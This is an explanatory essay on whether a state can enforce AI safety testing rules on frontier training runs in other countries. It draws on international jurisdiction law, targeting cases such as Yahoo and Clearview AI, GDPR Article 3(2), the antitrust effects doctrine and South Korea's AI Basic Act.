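# Can a state enforce AI safety rules when training happens outside its borders?

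## What puts a training run outside a state's reach?

A training run is the computation, often lasting months, that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model from data. It starts with a very large set of more or less random numbers. A program uses them to make predictions about examples in the data, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this process an enormous number of times. The final numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and training one usually takes a very large amount of computing power.

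Some governments want AI developers to follow safety rules during training, such as testing for dangerous abilities before a run ends. A government can send an inspector to a company in its own capital, but enforcement is harder when the company, its engineers and its chips are all in other countries, as is usual for most governments.

### From the data centre to the user

A finished model can cross a border in two ways. The developer may publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer cannot recall those copies. Or the developer may keep the weights and sell remote access, in which case a customer's question goes to a server abroad, where the model runs, and only the answer comes back. The developer can change or withdraw this kind of model at any time. Sometimes it also keeps a copy of the weights in a data centre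 near its customers, on their side of the border.

Release, in either form, is the last of three stages at which a safety rule might apply. The first is training and testing, when developers save copies of the unfinished model that testers can examine while there is still time to change course. The second is internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside its own company, which may begin long before outsiders hear of the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers using highly capable models for AI research itself, with limited outside oversight.

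Lawmakers have mostly focused on the release of AI models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces this to product regulation, which imposes duties once a product enters the market and assumes that the dangers come from outside use. Regulators can also observe a released model, but they can see very little of one used only inside a company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, but that the word "deploy" could in most cases cover more than public or commercial release. Regulators may therefore already have the legal wording they need, though they would still have to find out that the model exists.

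### One developer, three countries

Suppose a developer has its headquarters and staff in one country, the home state. It trains its model in a rented data centre in a second country, the training state. It sells remote access to customers in a third country, the market state, where it has no office, employees or servers. The market state's government wants independent safety tests during training.

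The industry already separates A from B. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Their engineers do not need to be near the chips either, because "you can dial in remotely", as the researcher Lennart Heim said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of American chip controls. Epoch AI's 2025 list of large AI sites includes Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi with the American company OpenAI as its user. Chinese customers also use cloud computing outside China. When A and B are the same country, as with an American developer training in Texas, C's position is much the same, except that it deals with one foreign government instead of two.

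Very few countries could be B for a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. That leaves under a fifth for all other countries. Even China is far behind the United States. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Germany, Japan and France, which traditionally led in high-performance computing, were only marginal in the 2025 list.

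Ownership of AI computing power is about as concentrated as its location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The commentator Dror Poleg sorted Epoch's database of notable models by associated country and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used in frontier training.

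These figures are only rough proxies for how much frontier training could happen in a country, because much of the world's AI computing power is not in the hands of the top developers. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), working with Epoch's data up to July 2025, treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because little about China's computing infrastructure is public. Brazil and Kenya would still be C even if China's share were larger.

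### Making rules, judging and enforcing

A state's jurisdiction is its authority over people, things and events. The International Law Commission (2006), the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, divides jurisdiction into three powers. C uses the power to make rules when its parliament passes a law requiring tests during training. It uses the power to judge when a court in C hears a case against the developer under that law, and the power to enforce when officials in C freeze a bank account or search a building to make the developer obey.

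According to the Commission, a court may not apply a law, and officials may not enforce it, unless the state had the right to make it. But a state can have the right to make a law without having the right to enforce it in the place where the offender lives.

The classic source on how far a state's law reaches beyond its borders is the Lotus case. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided with the Turkish ship Boz-Kourt on the high seas. The Boz-Kourt sank, and eight Turks died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France protested, and the two governments agreed to put the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice.

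France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law giving it jurisdiction over a foreigner's act on a foreign ship. Turkey answered that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The Court sided with Turkey in 1927. *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* records that the judges split six to six and the President's casting vote decided the case.

The judges held that a state has "a wide measure of discretion" within its own territory to apply its laws and the jurisdiction of its courts to acts that took place elsewhere. But it may not use its power "in any form" on another state's soil unless custom or a treaty allows this. They also reasoned that because the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which they treated like Turkish territory, Turkey could regard the offence as committed on its own soil.

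Demons's presence in Turkey mattered a great deal. The article of the Turkish Penal Code that France believed the prosecutors had used covered a foreigner's offence abroad only if the police arrested the offender in Turkey. If the Lotus had turned back to Marseille, the article would not have applied to Demons, and Turkey could not have sent police to France to arrest him. A developer that sells remote access never has to enter the state where its customers are.

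Lawyers no longer accept the more generous half of the judgment as it stands. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* finds that states in practice behave more as a 1935 Harvard research project proposed, applying their laws abroad only where they can name a recognised ground. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion and adds that states do object when others overreach. The two accounts are not wholly independent, because the second relies partly on an earlier book by Ryngaert. But it was written by both European and Chinese lawyers, and their agreement gives the conclusion some weight. Both accounts keep the stricter half as the general rule, so officials need permission to enforce their laws abroad.

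### The grounds for making rules

Four grounds matter for AI training. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a summary that American jurists published in 1987, has a line for each:

- Territory: a state may regulate conduct that takes place wholly or in substantial part on its soil.
- Nationality: a state may regulate what its own citizens and companies do, at home or abroad.
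- Effects: a state may regulate conduct abroad that has, or aims to have, substantial effects inside its territory, although some lawyers doubt that this extends beyond economic law.
- Protection of the state: a state may regulate certain conduct by foreigners abroad that threatens its security or a few other vital interests.

States also claim jurisdiction over some crimes because the victim was one of their nationals, and over a few, such as genocide, wherever they happen, but neither ground was designed for regulating companies.

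In the example, B has a claim over the training run based on territory, and A has a claim over the developer based on nationality. C has neither, but it does have a territorial claim over the developer's sales to customers in C, which is why such a country usually starts with sales. To regulate the training itself, C must either make tests during training a condition of sale or base its claim on the training's effects or on its own security. China's Data Security Law is a loose precedent for the security argument. According to van Benthem and colleagues, it makes anyone who processes data outside China to the detriment of Chinese national security legally liable, and a training run involves processing data on a very large scale.

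Even a good claim to jurisdiction would not be exclusive. A and B could each have their own, possibly incompatible, rules for the same run, and no rule of customary international law determines whose rules take priority.

### What C can do by default

C can do a good deal on its own territory. It can pass the testing law if it can defend one of the grounds above, and its courts can hear a case as far as its procedure allows. Its officials can ban the sale, take any money the developer keeps in C, and arrest an executive who visits, much as the Turkish authorities arrested Demons.

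C cannot send inspectors into the data centre in B, seize chips or weights there, or search the developer's offices in A unless the government concerned consents. The developer's permission alone would not entitle C's officials to use public powers in B.

It is less clear whether C may inspect a model remotely. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats opening publicly available data as an act within a state's own territory, even if the server is abroad. It does not extend this to data on a private computer abroad that the owner never meant to be accessible. By that reasoning, C's testers could query a model on public sale from within C, or download an open-weight model and examine its internals. But they would need permission to test the model C wants to test, a half-trained one on a closed cluster in B.

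C could also order a cloud company with an office in C to hand over records that it keeps in B. States increasingly obtain data this way. Van Benthem and colleagues list this method among the open questions, because lawyers have not settled whether an order to a company at home amounts to enforcement abroad. An order like this only helps C if the company that owns the data centre in B also does business in C.

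A state without access to a training run can learn little about it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, and that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation. Laws often set their thresholds in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Even governments with more of the industry on their soil have no independent check on these figures. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on what developers reported.

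The remaining option is to ask A and B for consent, which they can give case by case or in advance by treaty. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, for instance, the authorities of one member may obtain stored data from another member's territory if the person entitled to disclose it freely agrees. Formal requests for legal assistance are slow, and a training run may be over before the answer arrives. The developer can also choose a different B for its next run. Van Benthem and colleagues raise this worry about data processing in general, where a company can pick the location with the most convenient law or split the work between servers in several countries. The worry is weaker for frontier training while so few places have enough chips and electricity, although Ansari lists training spread over several sites among the threats to any system of control.

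C can also go to the developer directly. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests models before release by agreement with developers, though it has no legal power to require this. C could propose the same arrangement and ask for the tests to start during training. The developer is free to refuse, and how much it loses by refusing depends mostly on how much it wants customers in C.

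## When does dealing with people in a country bring a foreign company under its law?

A developer may come under C's law by serving customers there. Courts in many countries use a targeting test, under which a foreign company becomes subject to local rules once it directs its activity at people in the country, wherever its offices and servers are. Judges developed this test in cases about newspapers, websites and hotels, and they have disagreed about how much activity directed at a country is enough.

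### Yahoo's auctions

In 2000 the Union of Jewish Students of France and LICRA, a French group that campaigns against racism and antisemitism, sued the American company Yahoo in Paris. Users of Yahoo's American auction site were offering about a thousand Nazi objects for sale, and French criminal law forbade displaying them. Yahoo answered that it ran the site from the United States for Americans, and that the US Constitution protected the listings as free speech.

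Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez applied French law to Yahoo's auction site, though he accepted that it was mainly for Americans, given its language, currency and delivery terms. It was enough for him that Nazi memorabilia could interest buyers anywhere, that people in France could see it, and that Yahoo evidently knew when a visitor was French, because it showed such visitors advertisements in French.

Yahoo also argued that it could not reliably block French users. Three experts consulted by the judge, including Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, estimated that Yahoo could correctly identify about 70% of users in France from their internet addresses alone, and about 90% if it also asked the rest where they were. In November 2000 the judge gave Yahoo three months to block French access to the auctions or be fined 100,000 francs for each day of delay. The order did not restrict what Yahoo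 could show Americans.

Yahoo did not pay, and in December it asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. A few weeks later, it banned items associated with hate groups from its auctions worldwide, and said the French order was not the reason. The California court ruled for Yahoo in 2001, but in 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed the case without deciding the free speech question. Three of its eleven judges thought the dispute was premature and three others thought California had no jurisdiction over the French groups, so a majority favored dismissal. The groups had never tried to collect the penalty.

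Yahoo removed most of what the French judge had objected to, although no American court ever made it do so. It is hard to say how much the French order influenced that decision. Yahoo had a subsidiary and a reputation to protect in France, but the judge had ruled out collecting the penalty from the subsidiary, and the bad publicity alone might have been enough to persuade Yahoo.

### What American courts mean by aiming

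In 2006, the American judges had to decide whether the two French groups had aimed their conduct at California. They used a test from *Calder v. Jones* (1984). The *National Enquirer*, based in Florida, had printed a story about the actress Shirley Jones, who lived in California, and she sued the writer and the editor in California. Both had worked on the article in Florida, but the US Supreme Court let the case go ahead because their intentional acts were "expressly aimed" at California. They had written about her life there and knew that the magazine had its largest readership in the state.

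The two journalists had compared themselves to a welder in Florida who works on a boiler that later explodes in California. The Court left the welder's case open and replied that the journalists were not accused of "mere untargeted negligence". A developer that trains a model carelessly looks more like the welder than the journalists, since it usually has no particular country in mind.

Websites made it harder to judge whether a company was aiming at a particular place, because people everywhere can open them. In *Zippo v. Zippo Dot Com* (1997), a federal court in Pennsylvania proposed a sliding scale. Courts would have jurisdiction over sites that did business with local people, but not over passive sites that only displayed information. For interactive sites in between, the result depended on how commercial the exchange was. The defendant, a Californian news service, had about 3,000 paying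 subscribers in Pennsylvania, so the lighter manufacturer Zippo could sue it there for using the Zippo name. The scale became less useful as nearly every site became interactive.

*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) applied the test to a modern online service. Brandon Briskin bought sportswear on an iPhone while in California. Shopify, a Canadian company that processes payments for online shops, allegedly placed tracking files on the phone, collected Briskin's data and built a profile from it without consent. Shopify argued that Californian courts had no jurisdiction because it treated California like everywhere else. A district court and three appeals judges agreed, but a larger panel of the same appeals court reversed them. The majority held that a company that knowingly takes data from a device in California has aimed its conduct at California, even if it does the same in every other state. Judge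 Consuelo Callahan, the only dissenter, objected that jurisdiction would now depend on where buyers carried their phones.

The ruling allowed the lawsuit to proceed but did not find that Shopify had done anything wrong, and it binds only the federal courts in the western United States. Its reasoning still matters for AI developers, because a company selling remote access to a model would naturally argue that it serves the whole world and targets nobody.

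### The European list of clues

The EU's Court of Justice took up the same problem in 2010, in two cases it decided together, *Pammer* and *Hotel Alpenhof*. Peter Pammer, who lived in Austria, booked a voyage on a cargo ship with a German company after reading about it online. The ship did not match the description, so he refused to board and sued in Austria for the rest of his money. Oliver Heller, who lived in Germany, booked rooms at an Austrian hotel he had found online and left without paying, and the hotel sued him in Austria. Under EU rules, if a trader has directed its business to a consumer's home country, the consumer may sue the trader there, and the trader may sue the consumer only there.

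A website that people in a country can open is not enough, the Court held, and neither is an email address on it. The trader must have been willing to do business with consumers there before the contract was made. The Court listed clues that national judges could weigh:

- the international nature of the business, such as tourism
- directions to the premises from other countries
- a language or currency not normally used in the trader's own country, with the option to book in that language
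- telephone numbers with an international code
- payments to a search engine to reach customers in other countries
- a web address ending in something other than the trader's national domain, such as ".com"
- mentions of customers from several countries

The Court left it to the Austrian judges to apply the list to the ship and the hotel. Under these rules, a company can mostly choose whether a country's courts have authority over it. A developer directs its business to C if it quotes prices in C's currency and advertises there, but probably not if it only fails to block visitors from C.

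### The two branches of Article 3(2)

*Calder*, *Briskin* and *Pammer* are about the power to judge, and another body of law settles what the defendant should have done. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, uses targeting to decide whom its rules bind. Article 3(2) applies those rules to an organisation with no establishment in the EU if it handles personal data of people who are in the EU and the handling is "related to" one of two activities:

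- **Offering:** offering goods or services to those people, whether or not they have to pay.
- **Monitoring:** monitoring their behaviour, as far as it takes place in the EU.

The offering branch follows *Pammer*. Under the GDPR's preamble, language, currency and references to local customers can be signs of an offer, but an accessible website alone is not enough. The monitoring branch goes further because it can cover a company that wants no customers in Europe. The United Kingdom kept both branches in its version of the GDPR when it left the EU.

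### Clearview AI

The hardest test of the monitoring branch has been Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. Clearview's programs copy photographs of faces from the open internet, along with the page address and any name or caption. An algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system stores similar faces close together. A client, usually a police force, uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back similar faces with links to their sources. According to the Austrian digital rights group noyb, Clearview says it has more than 60 billion photos.

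Clearview's database includes Europeans because the company collects images of faces from everywhere. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said nobody could tell from a public photo whether a person was French, so the company could not delete the data of French residents.

Campaigners filed complaints against Clearview AI in the UK, France, Italy, Greece and Austria on 27 May 2021 (Privacy International, *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*). The Dutch regulator opened its own investigation in March 2023 after people in the company's database complained (JURIST, *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros*, 2024). Regulators in all six countries found against the company.

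| Country | Date | Outcome | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million fine | No |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7,552,800 fine (about €9 million) | No, under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million fine | No |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million fine | No |
| France | 2023 | €5.2 million more for ignoring the order | No |
| Austria | May 2023 | Breach found, no fine | – |
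| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million fine | No |

Clearview had paid nothing toward the fines by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian journalists. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*, which covers a later complaint, also reports the fines as unpaid.

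Greece had trouble even delivering its decision. Its foreign ministry sent the papers to the consulate in New York, but according to a September 2024 note, nobody from Clearview had collected them. Solomon also quotes the Greek regulator as saying it could not register the fine for collection because the company has no economic activity in Europe. A Greek official said the regulator had chosen the maximum fine for its symbolic value and never expected to receive the money.

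Companies with a local office also leave fines unpaid. Ireland's regulator oversees many American technology firms with European headquarters in Dublin. By September 2026 it had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). But those fines fall due only after an Irish court confirms them, and the companies have property in Ireland that could be seized if they lose. Clearview, by contrast, did not challenge the EU decisions and ignored them.

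Some regulators and campaigners have since turned their attention to people and organisations they may be able to reach. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that they risked penalties for using Clearview, and looked into whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could face arrest if they travel to Europe.

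The decisions seem to have had little effect on the database. Clearview did tell the Hamburg regulator that it had deleted certain data, which seems to conflict with its claim that it cannot identify Europeans. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, and the journalists could apparently access its tool from there only by disguising their location. The fines may help keep it away, as CPO Magazine suggests, but they cannot explain why it left Britain, because it ended its trial there in March 2020, two years before the first fine.

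### Clearview's case in court

The UK is the only European country where Clearview contested its fine, so only British judges have tested its arguments. The company had no office in Britain, but British police bodies ran 721 searches during a trial of its service that began in June 2019. Linklaters' *Empty threats?* notes that once the police trial ended, Clearview could fall under UK law only through the branch covering companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the UK.

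Clearview raised serious objections, starting with the claim that it did not monitor anybody. It said that its software collected and indexed pictures, that no employee could see them, and that any watching was done by its clients. Those clients were foreign police and security bodies, or private contractors in the same field, in countries such as the United States, Brazil and Panama. Clearview argued that the UK would be interfering in another state's policing if British privacy law governed the tools that Brazilian police use to find a suspect. It also argued that a company abroad could not be expected to know what each client did with its search results. According to Computer Weekly, Clearview has also defended the product as useful, saying that police had used it to track down hundreds of criminals and identify victims of child abuse.

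Clearview initially won in the First-tier Tribunal, in *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023). The panel thought that Clearview's work was closely related to monitoring by its clients, which satisfied Article 3(2). But it held that the clients' policing and security work fell outside the law's scope, and that Clearview therefore did too.

Two years later the Upper Tribunal reversed that result in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held that the exemption concerned the division of powers between the EU and its member states, not foreign governments or the companies that serve them. Both sides agreed that the law did not reach foreign states themselves. But the tribunal found that a private company did not share that protection just because it had states as customers, and that Clearview had not proved its private clients were exercising state authority.

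The judges then found that Clearview did monitor people. They compared it to a hotel that leaves a camera running in its lobby. The hotel is monitoring its guests even if nobody watches the recording, because it made the recording so that someone could. Clearview's system gathered pictures, sorted them by person and kept them ready for a client's search. It held images of one man before any client asked about him, including some that suggested he had a child and a partner, and others that showed him drinking, carrying a handgun and posing for police mugshots.

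The judges added, as a fallback, that even if only the clients were monitoring, Article 3(2) covers work "related to" monitoring by somebody else. Clearview's barrister accepted that the words could bear this meaning, but argued that a law reaching abroad should be read as narrowly as its wording allows. The judges disagreed, reasoning that legislators had expressly given this law effect abroad and that a strained, narrow reading would defeat that purpose. Clearview also claimed not to know what its clients did, but it had marketed the service as a way to learn about people.

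The ruling settled only that the regulator had the authority to act. The judges sent the question of whether Clearview had broken the rules back to the lower tribunal, and in December 2025 they gave the company permission to appeal, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December. The three issues are whether Clearview monitors people itself, whether its work is related to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states puts that work outside the law's reach. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) takes this list from Privacy International, which supports the regulator in the case. In Privacy International's view, Clearview loses the whole appeal if the court finds that it monitors people itself.

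Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview has also argued that an order to delete data could end its business. This is its most troubling point. Yahoo could block most French users and leave the auctions open to everyone else, but if Clearview really cannot tell British faces from others, an order protecting people in Britain would apply to its whole database, including the parts that American police lawfully use. A regulator could reply that Clearview created this difficulty by collecting everyone's face without asking, but the UK would still be deciding for other countries.

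### A developer that sells in C

Suppose C has copied Article 3(2) word for word. The developer, which is based in A and trains in B, sells subscriptions to people in C, in C's language and currency. That is an offer under any version of the test, so C's data protection law governs how the developer handles its subscribers' data. If the developer sells only to companies, it could argue that the offering branch does not apply, because the text refers to offers to the people whose data is involved.

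The law may also cover the training run. In an earlier English case, *Soriano*, the Court of Appeal assumed that the people whose data a company handles need not be the people it offers its service to, as long as handling the data is related to offering the service. Neither side had argued the point, so the case is weak authority for it. But if the assumption is right, training a model on posts by C's residents could well be related to selling that model in C.

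Even then, C would gain authority over data but very little over safety. Its regulator could ask whether the developer had a legal basis for using the posts, had told people about it and could honour their deletion requests. Data protection regulators have already used such powers against AI training. The GDPR also requires a written assessment of high-risk uses of personal data, and the British regulator faulted Clearview for not having one. This assessment might cover the risk that a model leaks private details, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon. It would not be required if the developer had trained only on chemistry papers and computer code with the personal data removed.

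C's parliament could use the same trigger in a different law, one requiring any developer that offers a model to people in C to let independent testers check it for dangerous abilities during training. The targeting test would identify which companies had to obey, but it would not explain why C may regulate what they do in B. In the cases so far, the disputed conduct affected people in the country concerned fairly directly. Yahoo displayed the objects to them, Shopify allegedly took data from a phone in California, and Clearview stored images of their faces. Skipping a safety test in B affects people in C only later, through the finished model, if at all.

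A training order would also be hard to confine to C. The developer can offer C a filtered version of its service, much as Yahoo could have blocked users in France, but it cannot sensibly pay for a second frontier training run just for C. C's rule would therefore govern a product that the developer sells all over the world, as a deletion order against Clearview would.

### A developer that only collects data, or does neither

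Suppose the developer refuses customers in C but trains on text and pictures copied from C's websites. Only the monitoring branch could apply, and Clearview is an imperfect precedent for it. The Upper Tribunal accepted that merely gathering data about people's behaviour would probably not count as monitoring. Clearview's conduct counted because it sorted the material by person and kept it for later searches about that person. A developer of a general-purpose model normally keeps no such files, and training turns the text into weights without sorting it by person. The argument for monitoring would be stronger if the developer marketed its model as a tool for profiling people, and weaker if the Court of Appeal narrows the ruling.

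Neither branch covers a developer that has no customers in C and trains on no personal data from there. Such a developer might use its model only internally, or sell it everywhere except C. The model could still do harm in C, for instance if thieves stole the weights and used them to attack C's hospitals. An open-weight model is a harder case, because an offer can be free of charge under the GDPR, but a download page addressed to no one in particular looks much like the merely accessible website in *Pammer*.

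A developer could deliberately avoid both branches by turning away customers in C and removing C's residents from its training data. Turning away customers is easier, and Clearview had already done so in Britain when the regulator fined it. Residents are hard to remove because they appear on websites all over the world, often with nothing to show where they live.

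## Can harm felt at home justify rules for conduct abroad?

C can still use the effects doctrine against a developer that avoids both branches. The doctrine rests on what foreign conduct does inside a state's territory, regardless of whom the company meant to serve. Judges developed it mainly in competition law (antitrust law in the US), because companies that fix prices in one country often raise prices in others.

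The idea came from criminal law. In 1911 the US Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for acts committed elsewhere "intended to produce and producing detrimental effects within it", as if the person had been in the state. A federal appeals court later quoted this line in *United States v. Pizzarusso* as an apt definition of the principle.

### American courts and foreign cartels

The leading case is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), usually called Alcoa. French, German, Swiss, British and Canadian aluminium producers had formed a cartel in 1931 to limit their output. In 1936 they agreed that members would pay royalties on output above a quota, and that exports to the United States would count towards that quota. Judge Learned Hand held that a state may penalise even foreigners for conduct abroad "that has consequences within its borders which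 the state reprehends".

Hand required both an intention to affect American imports and an actual effect on them. A cutback in Europe might unintentionally raise American prices, and Hand thought Congress could not have wanted to outlaw that, given the diplomatic trouble it would cause. He also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the law did not cover a cartel that aimed at the United States but had no effect there.

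There was little evidence that the agreement had actually affected imports. The trial judge had found no effect, since imports had risen. Hand pointed out that American production had risen faster, so imports had fallen from about 15.6% of domestic output to 12.6%, but he would not infer from this that the cartel had reduced them. Instead he shifted the burden of proof to the Canadian company. Because the producers had deliberately included American imports in the agreement, the company had to show that the agreement had not affected them, and it lost.

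The U.S. Supreme Court (1993) adopted much the same rule in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California*. The plaintiffs accused London reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) of conspiring to limit cover for pollution in North America. They alleged that this had made such cover almost impossible to buy in California. The Court held that American antitrust law covers conduct abroad that was intended to have a substantial effect in the United States and "did in fact produce" one.

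By then Congress had written its own test in the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982. The statute, which does not mention intent, takes most foreign commerce out of American antitrust law unless the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American commerce and that effect gives rise to a claim under that law.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd. v. Empagran S.A.* (2004) on the second requirement. Vitamin makers had fixed prices around the world, and distributors from Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama sued in the United States over vitamins they had bought elsewhere. American buyers could sue over higher American prices, but the Court held that those prices did not entitle foreign buyers to sue over their own separate losses. By the same logic, C could regulate a foreign training run because of harm in C, but it could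 not strengthen its case by adding the harm that the model does in other countries.

American courts are still working out how close the link must be. Seagate, which makes hard disk drives, says a cartel led its foreign subsidiaries to overpay for components. In January 2026 a federal appeals court allowed the company to argue that prices negotiated in the United States had directly determined what the subsidiaries paid, according to Wolters Kluwer's *How Far Is Too Far?*. One of the accused suppliers has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the docket for *NHK Spring Co., Ltd. v. Seagate Technology LLC* (2026) shows that in October the justices invited the federal government to give its views.

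### The European version

European judges adopted the doctrine later. In *A Ahlstrom Osakeyhtio And Others v Commission Of The European Communities*, the Wood Pulp case of 1988, foreign producers had fixed the prices of pulp they sold in the European Community, the EU's predecessor. The Court of Justice held that the decisive factor was where companies implemented an agreement, and did not rely on the agreement's effects. These producers had implemented theirs by selling to buyers in the Community, whether or not they had a branch there. If the law depended on where companies made their agreement, they could easily escape it by meeting somewhere else.

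In *Gencor* (1999), a lower EU court went further and upheld the European Commission's ban on a merger of Gencor's and Lonrho's South African platinum businesses. It reasoned that the European Community could apply its law if the merger would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect there. South Africa's competition authority had not objected to the merger, but the Commission found that the new company and its largest rival would together have dominated the world market. The European Court of Justice's press release *The concentration between Gencor and Lonrho is incompatible with the common market* (1999) notes that the two companies' sales in the Community exceeded the legal threshold of 250 million ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro.

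Competition Bulletin (2017), a legal blog, points out that the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, first accepted this test in a case about the chipmaker Intel. Intel had made deals with Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, to keep processors made by its rival AMD out of Lenovo's notebooks. Intel argued that the deals concerned chips for delivery in China and that any effect in Europe was negligible. The court's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2017) rejected both points. It held that effects only need to be probable to count as foreseeable, and that courts should look at a company's conduct as a whole. The Lenovo deals were part of a wider strategy against AMD, and judging them one at a time would have let parts of that strategy escape EU law. The judges sent the case back to the lower court for other reasons but left its ruling on jurisdiction in place.

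The requirement that an effect be foreseeable, immediate and substantial also limits the European test. Cedric Ryngaert argues in his case note *Gencor Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (Unijuris, 2014) that without this requirement, the sales thresholds in the merger rules could catch almost any large foreign merger.

### Comity and the presumption against reaching abroad

Almost any large business decision has some effect in many countries, so the doctrine can give a dozen governments a claim over the same conduct. The legal scholar David Gerber objected that it expands the regulating state's rights without an effective way to protect other states' interests. The usual answer is comity, the respect that one state's courts and lawmakers show for another's laws and interests even where international law does not strictly require it.

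Comity has been a weak defence once a court finds that the law applies. In *Hartford Fire* the British government told the Supreme Court that Parliament had its own system for regulating the London reinsurance market and that the reinsurers had done nothing wrong under it. Five of the nine justices saw no conflict, because the reinsurers could obey both countries' laws by not conspiring. The EU court reasoned similarly in *Gencor*, where South Africa had allowed the merger but had not required it. Ryngaert criticises this reasoning as too narrow, since the Commission's ban on the merger reduced South Africa's freedom to run its own economy.

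An AI developer would have the same difficulty. If B permits untested training runs and C requires tests, the developer can comply with both by testing. It would have a better argument if A or B prohibited something C required, for instance if A's export controls barred the developer from giving C's testers the weights.

Comity has had more influence on how judges read unclear laws. In *Empagran* the Supreme Court said that it normally interprets an ambiguous statute to avoid "unreasonable interference with the sovereign authority of other nations". Germany, Canada and Japan had filed briefs against letting the foreign buyers sue. The Court rejected the plaintiffs' suggestion that judges could weigh foreign interests case by case. It thought this too complicated to work, because even in this fairly simple case the experts disagreed about whether more lawsuits would deter cartels or discourage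 cartel members from confessing.

American judges also presume that Congress legislates only for the United States unless a statute clearly indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court applied this presumption strictly in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Australian investors had bought shares in an Australian bank on an Australian exchange and sued in New York, alleging that a Florida subsidiary had inflated its figures. For decades, lower courts had asked whether a fraud involved significant conduct or effects in the United States. The Court rejected that approach and limited the securities fraud law to trades in securities listed on American exchanges and U.S. trades in other securities.

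*Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) is closer to the AI problem. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for heavy machinery, sued former European distributors that had sold copies under its brand, mostly in Europe. Four justices would have applied American trademark law to foreign sales that were likely to confuse consumers in the United States. The majority of five held that the infringing use of the trademark had to be domestic, even if foreign sales caused confusion at home.

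Antitrust law is different because Congress has given it an explicit effects test. Courts had applied it to conduct abroad for decades before an appeals court extended that reach to criminal prosecutions in *United States v. Nippon Paper* (1997). An American AI safety law would need similarly clear wording to cover training abroad. But the presumption against extraterritoriality is only a rule for reading American statutes, and C's parliament could avoid the problem by stating that its law applies to foreign conduct with effects in C.

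### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers "activities conducted outside South Korea that affect the domestic market or users", according to the legal publisher Chambers. The Act became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a partial translation by a research centre at Georgetown University.

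As described, the clause does not require the effect to be direct, substantial or foreseeable, but Korean judges may add those limits. Korea's competition law has had a similar clause since 2004, and in 2014 the Supreme Court read it as covering only direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effects. Lawyers also summarise the AI clause in slightly different ways. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes it as covering foreign companies whose systems "may affect" users in Korea. That wording could cover a model that has not yet affected anyone, whereas "affect" more naturally refers to something that has already happened.

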